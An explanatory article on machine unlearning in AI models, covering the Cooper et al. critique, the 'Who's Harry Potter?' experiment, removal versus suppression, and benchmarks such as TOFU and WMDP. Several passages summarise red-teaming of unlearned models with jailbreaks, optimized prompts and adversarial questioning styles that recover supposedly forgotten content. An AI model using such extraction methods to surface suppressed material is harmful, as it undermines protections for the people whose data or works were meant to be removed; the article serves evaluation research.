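# "Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think": how to judge a claim that an AI model has unlearned something

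## The paper and the claims it answered

Machine unlearning is a family of methods meant to undo the effect of chosen training data on an AI model or, in a broader sense of the term, to keep chosen content out of its outputs. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue that these are two different goals, that achieving one does not guarantee the other, and that unlearning is therefore not a general remedy for a model that holds or produces something it should not. They accept that the methods have uses but dispute that applying one is enough, by itself, to make a model comply with a law or policy.

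### What a model keeps of its training data

Given some text, a large language model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A token is a word or part of one. The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, also called weights, which are usually billions of numbers that start out random. During training, the developer's software feeds the model text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that can write.

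Such a model memorizes some of its training text well enough to reproduce passages word for word. It also generalizes, meaning it can handle text it has never seen. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, point out that the two are hard to tell apart, because a model will also repeat any sentence a user pastes in and asks it to repeat. Their test divides the length of a passage by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly, and counts the passage as memorized if the ratio is above one. By that test, Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations and none of a sample of news sentences written after its training.

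An administrator can delete one record from a database and leave the rest unchanged, because each record is stored in a known place. In a model, each training sentence slightly changes a great many parameters, later sentences change the same parameters again, and nobody can afterwards tell which part of a parameter's value came from which sentence. Deleting a file from the training dataset does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. The sure way to remove the file's influence is to retrain the model from scratch on the dataset without that file.

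Even that does not remove everything. Cooper and colleagues distinguish observed information, which is in the training data, from latent information, which a user can draw from the model although no training example contained it. For example, a model trained on many people's records may learn how age and address relate to illness. A user who enters a stranger's age and address may then get a good guess at the stranger's health, even though the stranger's record was never in the data.

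### From deleting data to controlling outputs

*Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2001) used the word "unlearning" before it became a privacy term. Its algorithm trained a support vector machine, a kind of classifier, by adding examples one at a time, and could run backwards to remove an example exactly. Cauwenberghs and Poggio wanted this "decremental unlearning" in order to get a fair estimate of how a classifier would perform on new data. A researcher could remove one example, check whether the classifier still got it right, and repeat this across the dataset without a fresh training run each time.

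In 2015 Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang used "machine unlearning" in the title of a security paper, now with the aim of making systems forget. The European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. Article 17, the "right to be forgotten", lets people ask an organization to erase their personal data. Whether that right covers a model trained on the data is contested, but the possibility gave researchers a reason to look for ways to honour a deletion request without retraining the model. Most of the models were classifiers, and the task was to remove the influence of certain data from their parameters.

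Generative AI changed what people wanted from "unlearning". When a model generates text or images, the output itself can be a problem, such as a page of a novel, a phone number or a recipe for a toxin. Researchers began to call a method "unlearning" if it made such outputs less likely, whether by training the finished model further or by adding filters around it. Cooper and colleagues say that these methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and look more like alignment, the training that steers a model's behaviour.

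"Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think" also reports a count of papers, which it calls cursory evidence. As of 4 December 2024, 810 papers on the preprint server arXiv matched "unlearn" or "model forgetting", the earliest from 1997. Of these, 428 were from 2024, more than from all earlier years together. Among the 790 papers since 2016, 106 named the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in the abstract. That is 13.4 percent (the paper prints 13.1, which is the share of all 810). The search for these terms covered only abstracts, so more papers may mention them in the body text, but most abstracts don't mention the law that gave the field much of its early purpose.

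### "Who's Harry Potter?"

By 2024, people were making large promises about unlearning. The interim scientific report for that year's AI Seoul Summit credited it with helping to remove dangerous capabilities, and a University of Texas news release said it helped generative AI "forget" copyrighted and violent content. An earlier claim from Microsoft is the most instructive, because the researchers released their model and other people examined it closely.

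In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) set out to make Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta with seven billion parameters, behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. The unlearning took about one GPU-hour (an hour of work by one graphics processor), while Meta's original training had taken over 184,000. In the blog post announcing the work, they compared the task to taking an ingredient out of a baked cake.

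Eldan and Russinovich explain that to forget the books, a model needs a substitute answer for each token, namely whatever a model that had never seen the books would have predicted. Running training in reverse, which penalizes the model whenever it predicts the next word of the books correctly, doesn't provide one. Most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot, so penalizing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" teaches the model to misunderstand "my name is". And if the penalty makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, "Hermione" becomes the top prediction.

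They estimated those answers in two ways and combined them. First they trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that its knowledge of them grew. Tokens whose scores rose in this "reinforced" copy probably belonged to Harry Potter, and the method marks them down:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha \cdot \text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each *v* is a list of scores, one for every possible next token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so only increases count, and α, which they set to 5, controls how much scores are marked down. Second, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They ran the baseline model on the text with these replacements and used its predictions as the starting scores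 in the formula. Then they trained the model for roughly 150 steps on the original text of the books, with the generic predictions as the correct answers.

By their own measures, it worked very well. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" as the next word fell from 22 percent to zero. They also used 300 prompts to get the model to continue a passage or show knowledge of the story, and its score for "familiarity" with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. On seven common benchmarks, the model lost at most 2.6 percentage points. They wrote in the abstract, "we effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content".

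The body of the paper is more careful. Eldan and Russinovich report a small number of leaks, such as the model still listing Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They concede that tests based on prompts could miss what a determined adversary would find, that the books' many odd names probably made the job easier, and that it is uncertain how far the technique would work on non-fiction, where the content lies in ideas. They also warn that the model might lose general knowledge about the series, and they invite others to try to recover the erased material. Some months after they put the blog post online on 4 October 2023, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, cited the work without these caveats in his keynote at the first Microsoft Research Forum. He said it showed that a little specialized training can make a model "forget everything it ever knew about Harry Potter".

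Outside tests had begun the same month as the announcement. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), researchers cut the first four books into about 1,000 chunks and used a statistical test to pick out 188 on which the unlearned model and the original scored almost alike. They gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each chunk and sampled 20 continuations. GPT-4 gave 5.3 percent of these at least four out of five for similarity to the real story. Because the researchers had picked chunks where unlearning had probably failed, this figure can't be applied to the books as a whole. The model's answers to plain questions are more revealing. It correctly answered that a dragon guarded the vaults at Gringotts, but attributed this to "the Harry Roper series by T.L. Knighton". It also gave the correct use of the spell "Alohomora", unlocking doors, but credited the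 spell to another invented series. The fine-tuning had changed the source the model named, but the model could still produce the fact.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, ran the most thorough examination. Some of their results favour the method. The unlearned model's familiarity with the books stayed below the original's when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, and jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's training) raised it only modestly. The method also worked better than instructing the original model to pretend not to know the books. But they suspected that the familiarity score overstated the unlearning, because a high score requires the model to write Harry Potter terms, which the training discouraged. They therefore tried trivia questions. The gap between the models was small on two-choice questions,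 and the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, identified the right answers to easy questions equally accurately in both models. Further training on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, brought the unlearned model's familiarity close to the original's. The unlearned model had also lost familiarity with related subjects, including English mythology.

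Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, ran the unlearned model on a 2019 iMac and got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter and two near misses from ten prompts. One answer defined "muggle" correctly but attributed the series to Terry Pratchett. Shostack called the original claim "overbroad", which seems fair, though ten prompts are too few to show how often the model leaks. Schwarzschild and colleagues used prompts that were optimized to force an affirmative reply and contained no hint of the answer. They drew out 57 percent of the correct Harry Potter answers from the original model and 50 percent from the unlearned one. Using a compression test, they found nearly as much Harry Potter text memorized after unlearning as before. They also got correct answers in Russian, although Lynch and colleagues had found that the unlearning carried over to that language. The most likely explanation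 for the difference is that one team asked questions and the other scored continuations.

These tests are also limited, because none of them compared the model with a Llama model that had never been trained on the books, and Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Meta's training data. A model trained without the seven novels would still get some trivia right, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about Hogwarts. The tests therefore refute, in several ways, the claim that the model could no longer recall Harry Potter content. They are weaker evidence of how much the text of the books still influenced the parameters, which prompting alone is poorly suited to determine. The method clearly suppressed the content, making the model less likely to continue a story in Rowling's world, but Eldan and Russinovich described this as erasure.

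### How the paper came about, and what it argues

The critique grew out of GenLaw, a series of meetings on generative AI and law. Its authors credit early conversations among the organizers of a GenLaw workshop in Washington and feedback on a draft at a second workshop during the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They include the copyright scholars Pamela Samuelson and Mark Lemley, as well as Nicolas Papernot and Christopher Choquette-Choo, who had helped write a much-cited 2021 paper on unlearning by retraining only part of a model. Some of the criticism therefore comes from people who developed unlearning methods.

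Several authors work for companies that have a stake in how unlearning is judged. After writing the paper, two took jobs at OpenAI, and others joined Anthropic, Meta, Google Research and Nvidia. They advise judges and regulators to expect reasonable best efforts, not perfect results, and a sceptical reader may notice that this suits such firms. Their advice to researchers suits the firms less, since it is not to claim that unlearning alone makes a model compliant with anything.

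The first version, of December 2024, had 35 authors and listed four "mismatches", the paper's word for gaps between what unlearning methods do and the goals they are said to serve. The revision of October 2025 has 37 authors and a fifth mismatch, and Cooper and colleagues published it in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In brief, the five are:

1. Suppressing outputs is no replacement for removing training data.
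2. Removing training data does not guarantee that outputs will be free of the content.
3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs.
4. A model is not the same thing as the uses people make of its outputs.
5. Unlearning can have unintended consequences for knowledge that nobody meant to touch.

The authors ran no new experiments on unlearning methods. They argued from definitions, examples and other people's results, which makes some of the listed mismatches harder to overturn than a measured failure rate would be. The second, third and fourth hold even for a model retrained from scratch, so a better algorithm would not remove them. The first and fifth depend more on current methods, and a method that left less behind in the parameters, or did less damage to neighbouring knowledge, would narrow both. The authors think technical solutions are unlikely to improve significantly "anytime soon",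 a forecast that, unlike the rest of the argument, can be checked against later experiments.

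## Deciding between removal and suppression

The first question to ask about an unlearning claim is exactly what the developer was trying to eliminate, and from where. "Harry Potter" could mean the text of the seven novels, the facts of the plot, or the ability to write a new scene set at Hogwarts. A developer could try to keep any of these out of the model's parameters, or only out of what the user sees. The answer determines which methods are useful, and for some targets no method of removal exists.

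### Three kinds of target

Cooper and colleagues define three targets. The simplest is observed information, which can be a sentence in a training example, such as "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", the number alone, or the set of all examples that mention Susan. A developer can search a dataset for this information and delete it.

Latent information is harder to target. Suppose one training example mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a birthday party on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The model may then infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. No example states this, so the only option for deletion is one of two harmless sentences. The inference may also be false, since Carlos might join the party by video call.

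Higher-order concepts are combinations of observed and latent information that show up in a model as knowledge, skills or abstractions, such as Spiderman, Marie Curie, Cubism, toxicity or mathematical reasoning. Cooper and colleagues admit that the boundary between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary, but they include the category because researchers often claim to have unlearned such concepts. The boundary around observed information matters more in practice, because removal methods act only on observed information.

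### Methods of removal

Retraining from scratch leaves out the forget set (the data to be unlearned) and uses only the retain set (everything else). This guarantees that the deleted examples themselves are fully removed, but every later deletion request requires another full training run.

Retraining also supplies the formal definition of removal. Training involves chance, because the parameters start out random and the examples arrive in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore produce different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, add that the reverse can happen too, with different datasets leading to the same parameters. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model thus proves little, and the definition instead compares distributions, meaning the range of models each procedure could produce and how probable each one is. Yoon,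 Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, write the criterion in this general form:

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is a model trained only on the retain set, and 𝓛 stands for the distribution of each. Dist is a chosen measure of distance, and τ is the largest distance allowed. If τ is zero, the removal is exact. A common choice of distance comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect a result. It requires that for every set T of possible models,

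$$\Pr[\Theta' \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in T] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with Θ′ and Θ_R swapped. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other. Nothing here requires the model to fail on the forget set. If a retrained model could still answer a question about the deleted data, because the answer follows from other data, the unlearned model should answer it too.

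Structural removal meets the exact version of this criterion with less computation. Most researchers call it "exact unlearning", a name Cooper and colleagues avoid because it suggests that the method can perfectly unlearn anything. The best-known example is the sharding method of Bourtoule and colleagues. The developer splits the training data at random into shards and trains a model on each one independently. The models vote on how to classify each new input. To delete an example, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model.

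Take one million examples in 20 equal shards of 50,000. One deletion means retraining one model on 49,999 examples, a twentieth of the full job. The saving shrinks when deletions come in batches, because they land in different shards. Any given shard has a 0.95 chance of escaping one random deletion and a 0.95²⁰ chance, about 36 percent, of escaping twenty. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

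$$20 \times (1 - 0.95^{20}) \approx 12.8$$

That comes to about 640,000 examples, so sharding saves only a little over a third of the work. With 60 deletions, about 19 of the 20 shards need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues also found that the gains disappear above roughly three requests per shard. They thought this was acceptable because, on the evidence they cite, people request deletion of only about one record per million.

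They also cut each shard into slices, added the slices to training one at a time, and saved the parameters before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last save made before the deleted example was added. For a single deletion request, this speeds up retraining by a factor of at most 1.5 on average, but it requires extra storage.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times faster, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 percentage points because each model had seen too few pictures of each category. In another image test, Bourtoule and colleagues recovered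 most of the accuracy by starting from a model already trained on public data. The guarantee then covers only the data added afterwards, a weakness they had pointed out in a rival method.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the sharding guarantee is exact only if the deletion requests are also "non-adaptive", meaning they don't depend on the models already trained. Requests prompted by something the model produced may break that condition. The paper's remedy is to draw the shards independently of one another.

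A developer has to set up structural removal before training starts, so it can't help with a finished language model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Cooper and colleagues add that it is very expensive even for new models of this size.

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model's parameters to resemble those of a retrained one. One early method, which Bourtoule and colleagues describe, takes a single calculated step towards the parameters that retraining would give, then adds random noise to mask any remaining influence. Such methods can come with a proof that the result satisfies the criterion for some ε and δ. They take much less computation than retraining, but the guarantee is probabilistic, and the proofs mostly rest on assumptions that suit simple models, such as linear ones. The same procedure may work well on a deep network, but the proof no longer applies.

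### Methods of suppression

Most methods that researchers call unlearning in generative AI are not designed to meet the criterion. They train the finished model further so that certain outputs become less likely. Yoon and colleagues group these methods by goal. Some penalize chosen words or answers, while others distort the model's internal activations so that it responds with confusion. Knowledge editing overwrites one fact with another, and refusal training teaches the model to say "I don't know". All of them need far less compute than retraining. "Who's Harry Potter?" used a single GPU-hour. They can also be aimed at latent information and concepts, which removal cannot target directly, but none of them guarantees that the model will never produce the content.

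Filters work around the model without changing it. An input filter checks the user's prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the response before the user sees it. Developers also put instructions in the system prompt, hidden text that accompanies every request. These measures are imprecise. A filter that blocks Spiderman also has to recognize him, probably because it was trained on pictures of him, so the system as a whole still contains the information the developer wanted to remove. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, doesn't come with these filters, so each developer who uses it has to add their own.

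Experts at a 2025 meeting agreed that most developers relied on suppression filters and that developers did not yet routinely use exact or approximate unlearning. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes the meeting, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, held on 17 July for academic researchers and data protection regulators. Their conclusion was expert opinion, not a survey of companies, and two of the four academics named, Cooper and Ken Ziyu Liu, had co-written the critique.

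The experts said removal is difficult partly because the data is hard to find. People write the same address in many ways, and training sets aren't organized by person. A developer could train a classifier to find every passage from the first Harry Potter book, but doing so for every copyrighted book may not be feasible. Changing the parameters can also damage unrelated abilities, so removing information about bioweapons might make a model worse at science or even at writing essays. Developers could save money by collecting deletion requests and honouring them all at the next scheduled retraining, but one expert doubted that this would work, because developers of mature models may prefer to update an existing base model and rarely train a new one from scratch. The experts were more hopeful about planning ahead, for example by training on safe data first and saving a copy of the model before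 adding data that might later need to be removed.

### Why neither replaces the other

At least one expert at the roundtable objected to relying on filters, arguing that users can get round them and that we should care about what a model stores, whatever it routinely outputs. Cooper and colleagues give a similar reason for their Mismatch 1, that suppression is no replacement for removal. Suppressed information may still be in the parameters, where it can affect other outputs or resurface under testing. Some complaints would stand even if the filter never failed. If a company trained a model on a woman's photographs without her consent, a promise never to display her face does not undo that use. Whether the law gives her a right to more is a separate question.

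Yoon and colleagues describe a company that trains its model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model. The company's model gets better at mathematics in general, but later has to unlearn those solutions. Suppression can stop the model from reproducing them, or make it refuse the original questions, while leaving it able to solve new problems with the skill it gained. Retraining without the solutions would take away whatever part of the skill came from them. To tell suppression from removal, a tester would need to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one on new problems. If the retrained model is just as good at mathematics, unlearning doesn't require the company's model to get worse.

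In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) describe the difference between removal and suppression from the standpoint of the people affected. They distinguish three states: never having known something (or having forgotten it exactly), having forgotten it imperfectly, and knowing it but choosing not to act on it. By "knowing" they mean only that a system has encoded something in a way that lets it reproduce or use it under the right conditions. Retraining achieves the first state, approximate unlearning usually achieves the second, and a filter achieves the third at best. They argue that people may want, and sometimes deserve, the first. The third might be enough for someone who only wants a phone number kept from strangers.

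Mismatch 2 is the converse, that removal does not ensure suppression. Even if a developer deletes every copy of Susan's phone number and retrains the model, it might still produce the number, because it has learned from other numbers what a phone number looks like. Removal makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

It is hard to choose which training data to delete when the target is a concept. Suppose a developer wants an image model that cannot draw Spiderman. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him would be too narrow, because photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween would remain. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form might work, but the model would lose far more than Spiderman. Any choice in between is a judgement call, and each one produces a different retrained model. A claim that an unlearned model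 "matches retraining" therefore means little until someone specifies which data was left out of the retraining.

Cooper and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, a family of image generators, as evidence. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper's doctoral dissertation, describes how a team trained it on roughly 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. That was under 3 percent of the size of the image dataset LAION. The training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include personal photographs in which he appears, such as holiday pictures from Disney World. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a figure that a court could well find substantially similar to Disney's.

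This is good evidence that a licence check is too narrow a way to choose the forget set. It is weaker evidence that models can recreate a character absent from their training data, because CommonCanvas was trained on people's snapshots of Mickey. The captions were also synthetic, and the software that wrote them may have added knowledge from outside the licensed pictures. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, generated SpongeBob SquarePants with the same family of models and say the character was absent from the training data. They cite the open licences as support, but the Mickey photographs show that an openly licensed picture can contain a protected character.

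Their test on ImageNet doesn't have this problem, because it compares a model with a version retrained without the forget set. Accuracy on the excluded images fell from 84 to 33 percent. But the researchers also had each model produce lists of plausible labels, calibrated to include the right one about 95 percent of the time, and the retrained model's lists included it almost as often as the original's. The retrained model was much less likely to pick the right label as its top answer, but it usually still listed that label as plausible.

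### The dispute over the name

Researchers disagree on how to classify "Who's Harry Potter?". Its subtitle uses the term "approximate unlearning". Yoon and colleagues class it as knowledge editing. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) list it under "untraining" in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*.

Cooper and colleagues deliberately define "machine unlearning" loosely enough to cover both removal and suppression, because researchers use the term for work on both. They don't argue that this is a good use of the term.

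Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that make a model exactly or approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified forget set. Their main reason is that this goal has a fixed target and a fixed standard of comparison, while other goals depend on somebody's policy. For example, someone has to decide whether forgetting how to make bombs includes forgetting general chemistry, or whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. They also argue that using the term loosely leads to bad measurement. Many benchmarks give a perfect forgetting score to a model that refuses every question, even though a retrained model would answer some correctly.

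They respond to the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model by asking researchers to name the substitute they compared against, or to claim only suppression. They would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each qualifier has its own guarantee and test.

Triantafillou and colleagues give "unlearning" almost the opposite meaning. They use "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues call unlearning, because it reverses the effect of training on particular examples. They keep "unlearning" for removing everything those examples represent, so that the model resembles one that never saw any instance of the concept. The term is an analogy with learning, which also has to generalize beyond the examples given. In their illustration, the forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the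 model still recognizes circles, because the retain set contains many others, but it fails on the star. After unlearning, it recognizes neither.

They argue that researchers who confuse the two will expect the wrong things of a method. In one study they cite, methods that worked when developers had found all the corrupted training data failed badly when developers had found only part of it. Some methods stop a model from producing a given sentence but not paraphrases of it. That is a failure if the aim was to remove the idea, but perhaps not if the aim was to undo training on the sentence. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't solve the Spiderman problem, because their definition refers to the complete set of training examples that show a concept, and they concede that developers may be unable to specify that set. Triantafillou also co-wrote the critique by Cooper and colleagues, which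 explains why the set is so hard to define.

Alkhatib and colleagues reject retraining as the standard and would define unlearning by what the model outputs. The share of acceptable outputs must be at least 1 − α on the retain set, and the share that fail the same test must be at least β on the forget set. The developer picks the test and the two numbers, and could then certify, for example, that a system reveals private information at most 1 percent of the time. They give three reasons for rejecting retraining. First, small changes in parameters can cause large changes in behaviour. Changing the first-layer weights by at most 2 percent overall cut one image classifier's accuracy by almost 20 points and another's by over 80. Second, a company could forge a training log that seems to prove it never used someone's data. Third, a retrained model may still produce what people object to.

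The first reason is weaker than it looks because it counts only against methods that bring two lists of parameters numerically close. The ε and δ criterion compares probabilities, and if two distributions of models are close in that sense, the distributions of their outputs are at least as close. The third reason is sound and repeats Mismatch 2. Their own guarantee also has a weakness, because it assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the calibration data, and someone trying to extract the content has good reason to avoid such prompts. They think existing statistical techniques for changing data can handle this problem.

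They also answer the objection that data protection law mainly concerns how companies process personal data, not what models output. They say that unlearning has other purposes and that separate work on the parameters should deal with where the data came from. This amounts to conceding that controlling outputs, however well certified, does not remove anyone's data.

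## Checking what the tests show

Developers usually test an unlearned model by asking it questions, and report success if the unwanted answers no longer appear. Cooper and colleagues object that this tests the model's outputs, while a claim of removal is about its parameters. They call this Mismatch 3, that a model is not equivalent to its outputs. The parameters may still hold information that the model doesn't output during the test. A model can also output information about a person whose records have been removed from its training data.

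In the paper's example of the first case, a developer deletes the records of a person called p₀ and retrains the model from scratch. The remaining data includes people who resemble p₀, called p₁ to pₙ, so a user who enters p₀'s address and demographic details can still get an answer that reveals something about p₀'s health. A tester who looked only at outputs would conclude that the removal had failed, although it was complete.

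Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem in *UnUnlearning*. Language models can use information that appears only in the prompt, so a user can supply the knowledge that the developer removed, and the model then behaves as if that knowledge had never been removed. They call this "ununlearning" and conclude that even exact unlearning is not enough to regulate content without filters. The problem hardly matters for a phone number, because a user who can type the number already has it, but it matters more for expertise, because someone may have a technical document and need a model to make sense of it.

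### How TOFU and WMDP keep score

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a benchmark that Pratyush Maini and colleagues released in 2024. It consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Researchers train a model on all of them and then make it unlearn 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model's earlier training included nothing about them. Researchers can therefore make a comparison model that was never trained on the forget set by training another copy on only the remaining authors, which takes little computation.

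For each question, TOFU compares how probable the model finds several wrong answers and a paraphrase of the right one:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{wrong}_i)^{1/|\text{wrong}_i|}}{P(\text{right})^{1/|\text{right}|}}$$

The exponents correct for the length of each answer. If the model knows the fact, the right answer is much more probable than the wrong ones and *R* is low. If it doesn't, *R* is closer to one. The main score, Forget Quality, is the p-value of a statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) of whether the unlearned model's ratios and the comparison model's ratios could come from the same distribution. A high score, such as 0.999, means that the test found no sign of a difference, not that 99.9 percent of the information is gone.

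The smallest forget set covers two authors and only 40 questions, which makes the test weak. Even if half of one model's ratios and 80 percent of the other's fell below some value, the p-value could still be just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test also measures only the probability the model assigns to answers that somebody else wrote, not what the model itself writes.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote the biology questions to cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Researchers test a model, apply an unlearning method and test it again. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Researchers hope the model's score will fall towards that figure while its scores on general knowledge tests change little. But a model would also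 score 25 percent if it still had the knowledge and training had only stopped it from choosing the right option. Cooper and colleagues add that the format doesn't allow open-ended reasoning, so it doesn't test what happens when a user supplies the missing material.

### A near-perfect score and a leaking model

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how well a good TOFU score shows that a model has forgotten something. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU's 200 authors, then applied four unlearning methods that change the model's parameters. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO penalize the original answers, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives. RMU distorts the model's internal activations when the subject to be forgotten comes up.

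The researchers then used a second language model to put the 40 questions to each unlearned model in eight adversarial styles. The questions were about two authors the models were meant to forget. A third model, the judge, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

| Method | Forget Quality | Average leakage | Range across the eight styles |
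|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |

Unlearning thus cut leakage by only 3 to 15 percentage points. For all four methods, leakage was at least 12.5 points lower on multiple-choice questions than on any other format tested. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks that use only multiple-choice questions.

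Some of the leaks are beyond doubt, because nobody could guess the sentences the models repeated. One unlearned model repeated word for word a sentence that credits an invented author with the Prix Goncourt, a real French literary prize. Another repeated a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style. Part of the explanation may be that TOFU's ratio uses a paraphrase of the right answer, while these models reproduced the original wording.

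The percentages are less reliable. A person who checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores agreed with the judge on seven. The judge gave 0.739 to a reply that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. It also gave 0.213 to an RMU reply that wrongly described a novelist as an expert on the programming language C#, and counted it as a leak. It gave a correct disclosure only 0.190, and did not count it as a leak. Across all 1,280 replies, however, the judge's scores closely followed a simple measure of word overlap with the reference answer (correlation 0.924).

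A larger gap is that Gupta and colleagues report no leakage rate for a model that was not trained on the two authors, although Forget Quality depends on such a model. That model could still guess some answers, such as that an author with a man's name is male. If it scored 30 percent on the same test, unlearning could have cut leakage by at most 57.5 points, and NPO's cut of 14.7 points would be about a quarter of that. If it scored 70 percent, NPO would have achieved 84 percent of the possible cut. The experiment shows that a model can have a Forget Quality of 0.999 and still leak, but it doesn't show how much of the knowledge survived.

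The same four models leaked very little when the researchers translated the questions into seven other languages. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95 percent) crossed the threshold, which this time was based on word overlap. The researchers give no figure for how the model answered the translated questions before unlearning, so the low rate may reflect how poorly a small model answers in Hindi or Arabic. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends TOFU to five languages and reports that forgetting carries over very unevenly between languages, most strongly between those that share a script and a family.

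### Testing whether the information is still there

Questioning a model can show that it still has some knowledge, but cannot prove that the knowledge is gone, however many questions the model fails to answer. Researchers have therefore trained unlearned models a little further to see whether the knowledge returns, an effect known as relearning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a definition. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained parameters and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

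$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. In other words, the unlearned parameters would look the same, apart from chance, if the true answer had been different.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimated it. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, trained it again on four fifths of them, and tested it on the last fifth. Because the facts were unrelated, the extra training could not teach the answers in the test. They compared the result with that of the original model after the same training:

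$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for facts the model had learned in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. This held for all three methods tested and for dates of historical events, general exam questions and a cleaned-up version of WMDP.

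The result was different for random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by further training. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods stayed below 35 percent. That is close to what a model without the knowledge would score, since one that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added late in training is superficial and easier to remove. If so, TOFU is too easy a test, because all its facts are added late, while the data people want removed from a commercial model is mostly in the pretraining set.

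Feng, Xu and colleagues distrust recovery experiments in general. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, they argue that some of these experiments add substantial new information to the model and so re-teach what they claim to recover. They also found that results vary a lot from task to task. Two of the researchers, Zhili Feng and Avi Schwarzschild, had earlier found that the Harry Potter model still held much of the text it was meant to forget, so they are not defending unlearning methods.

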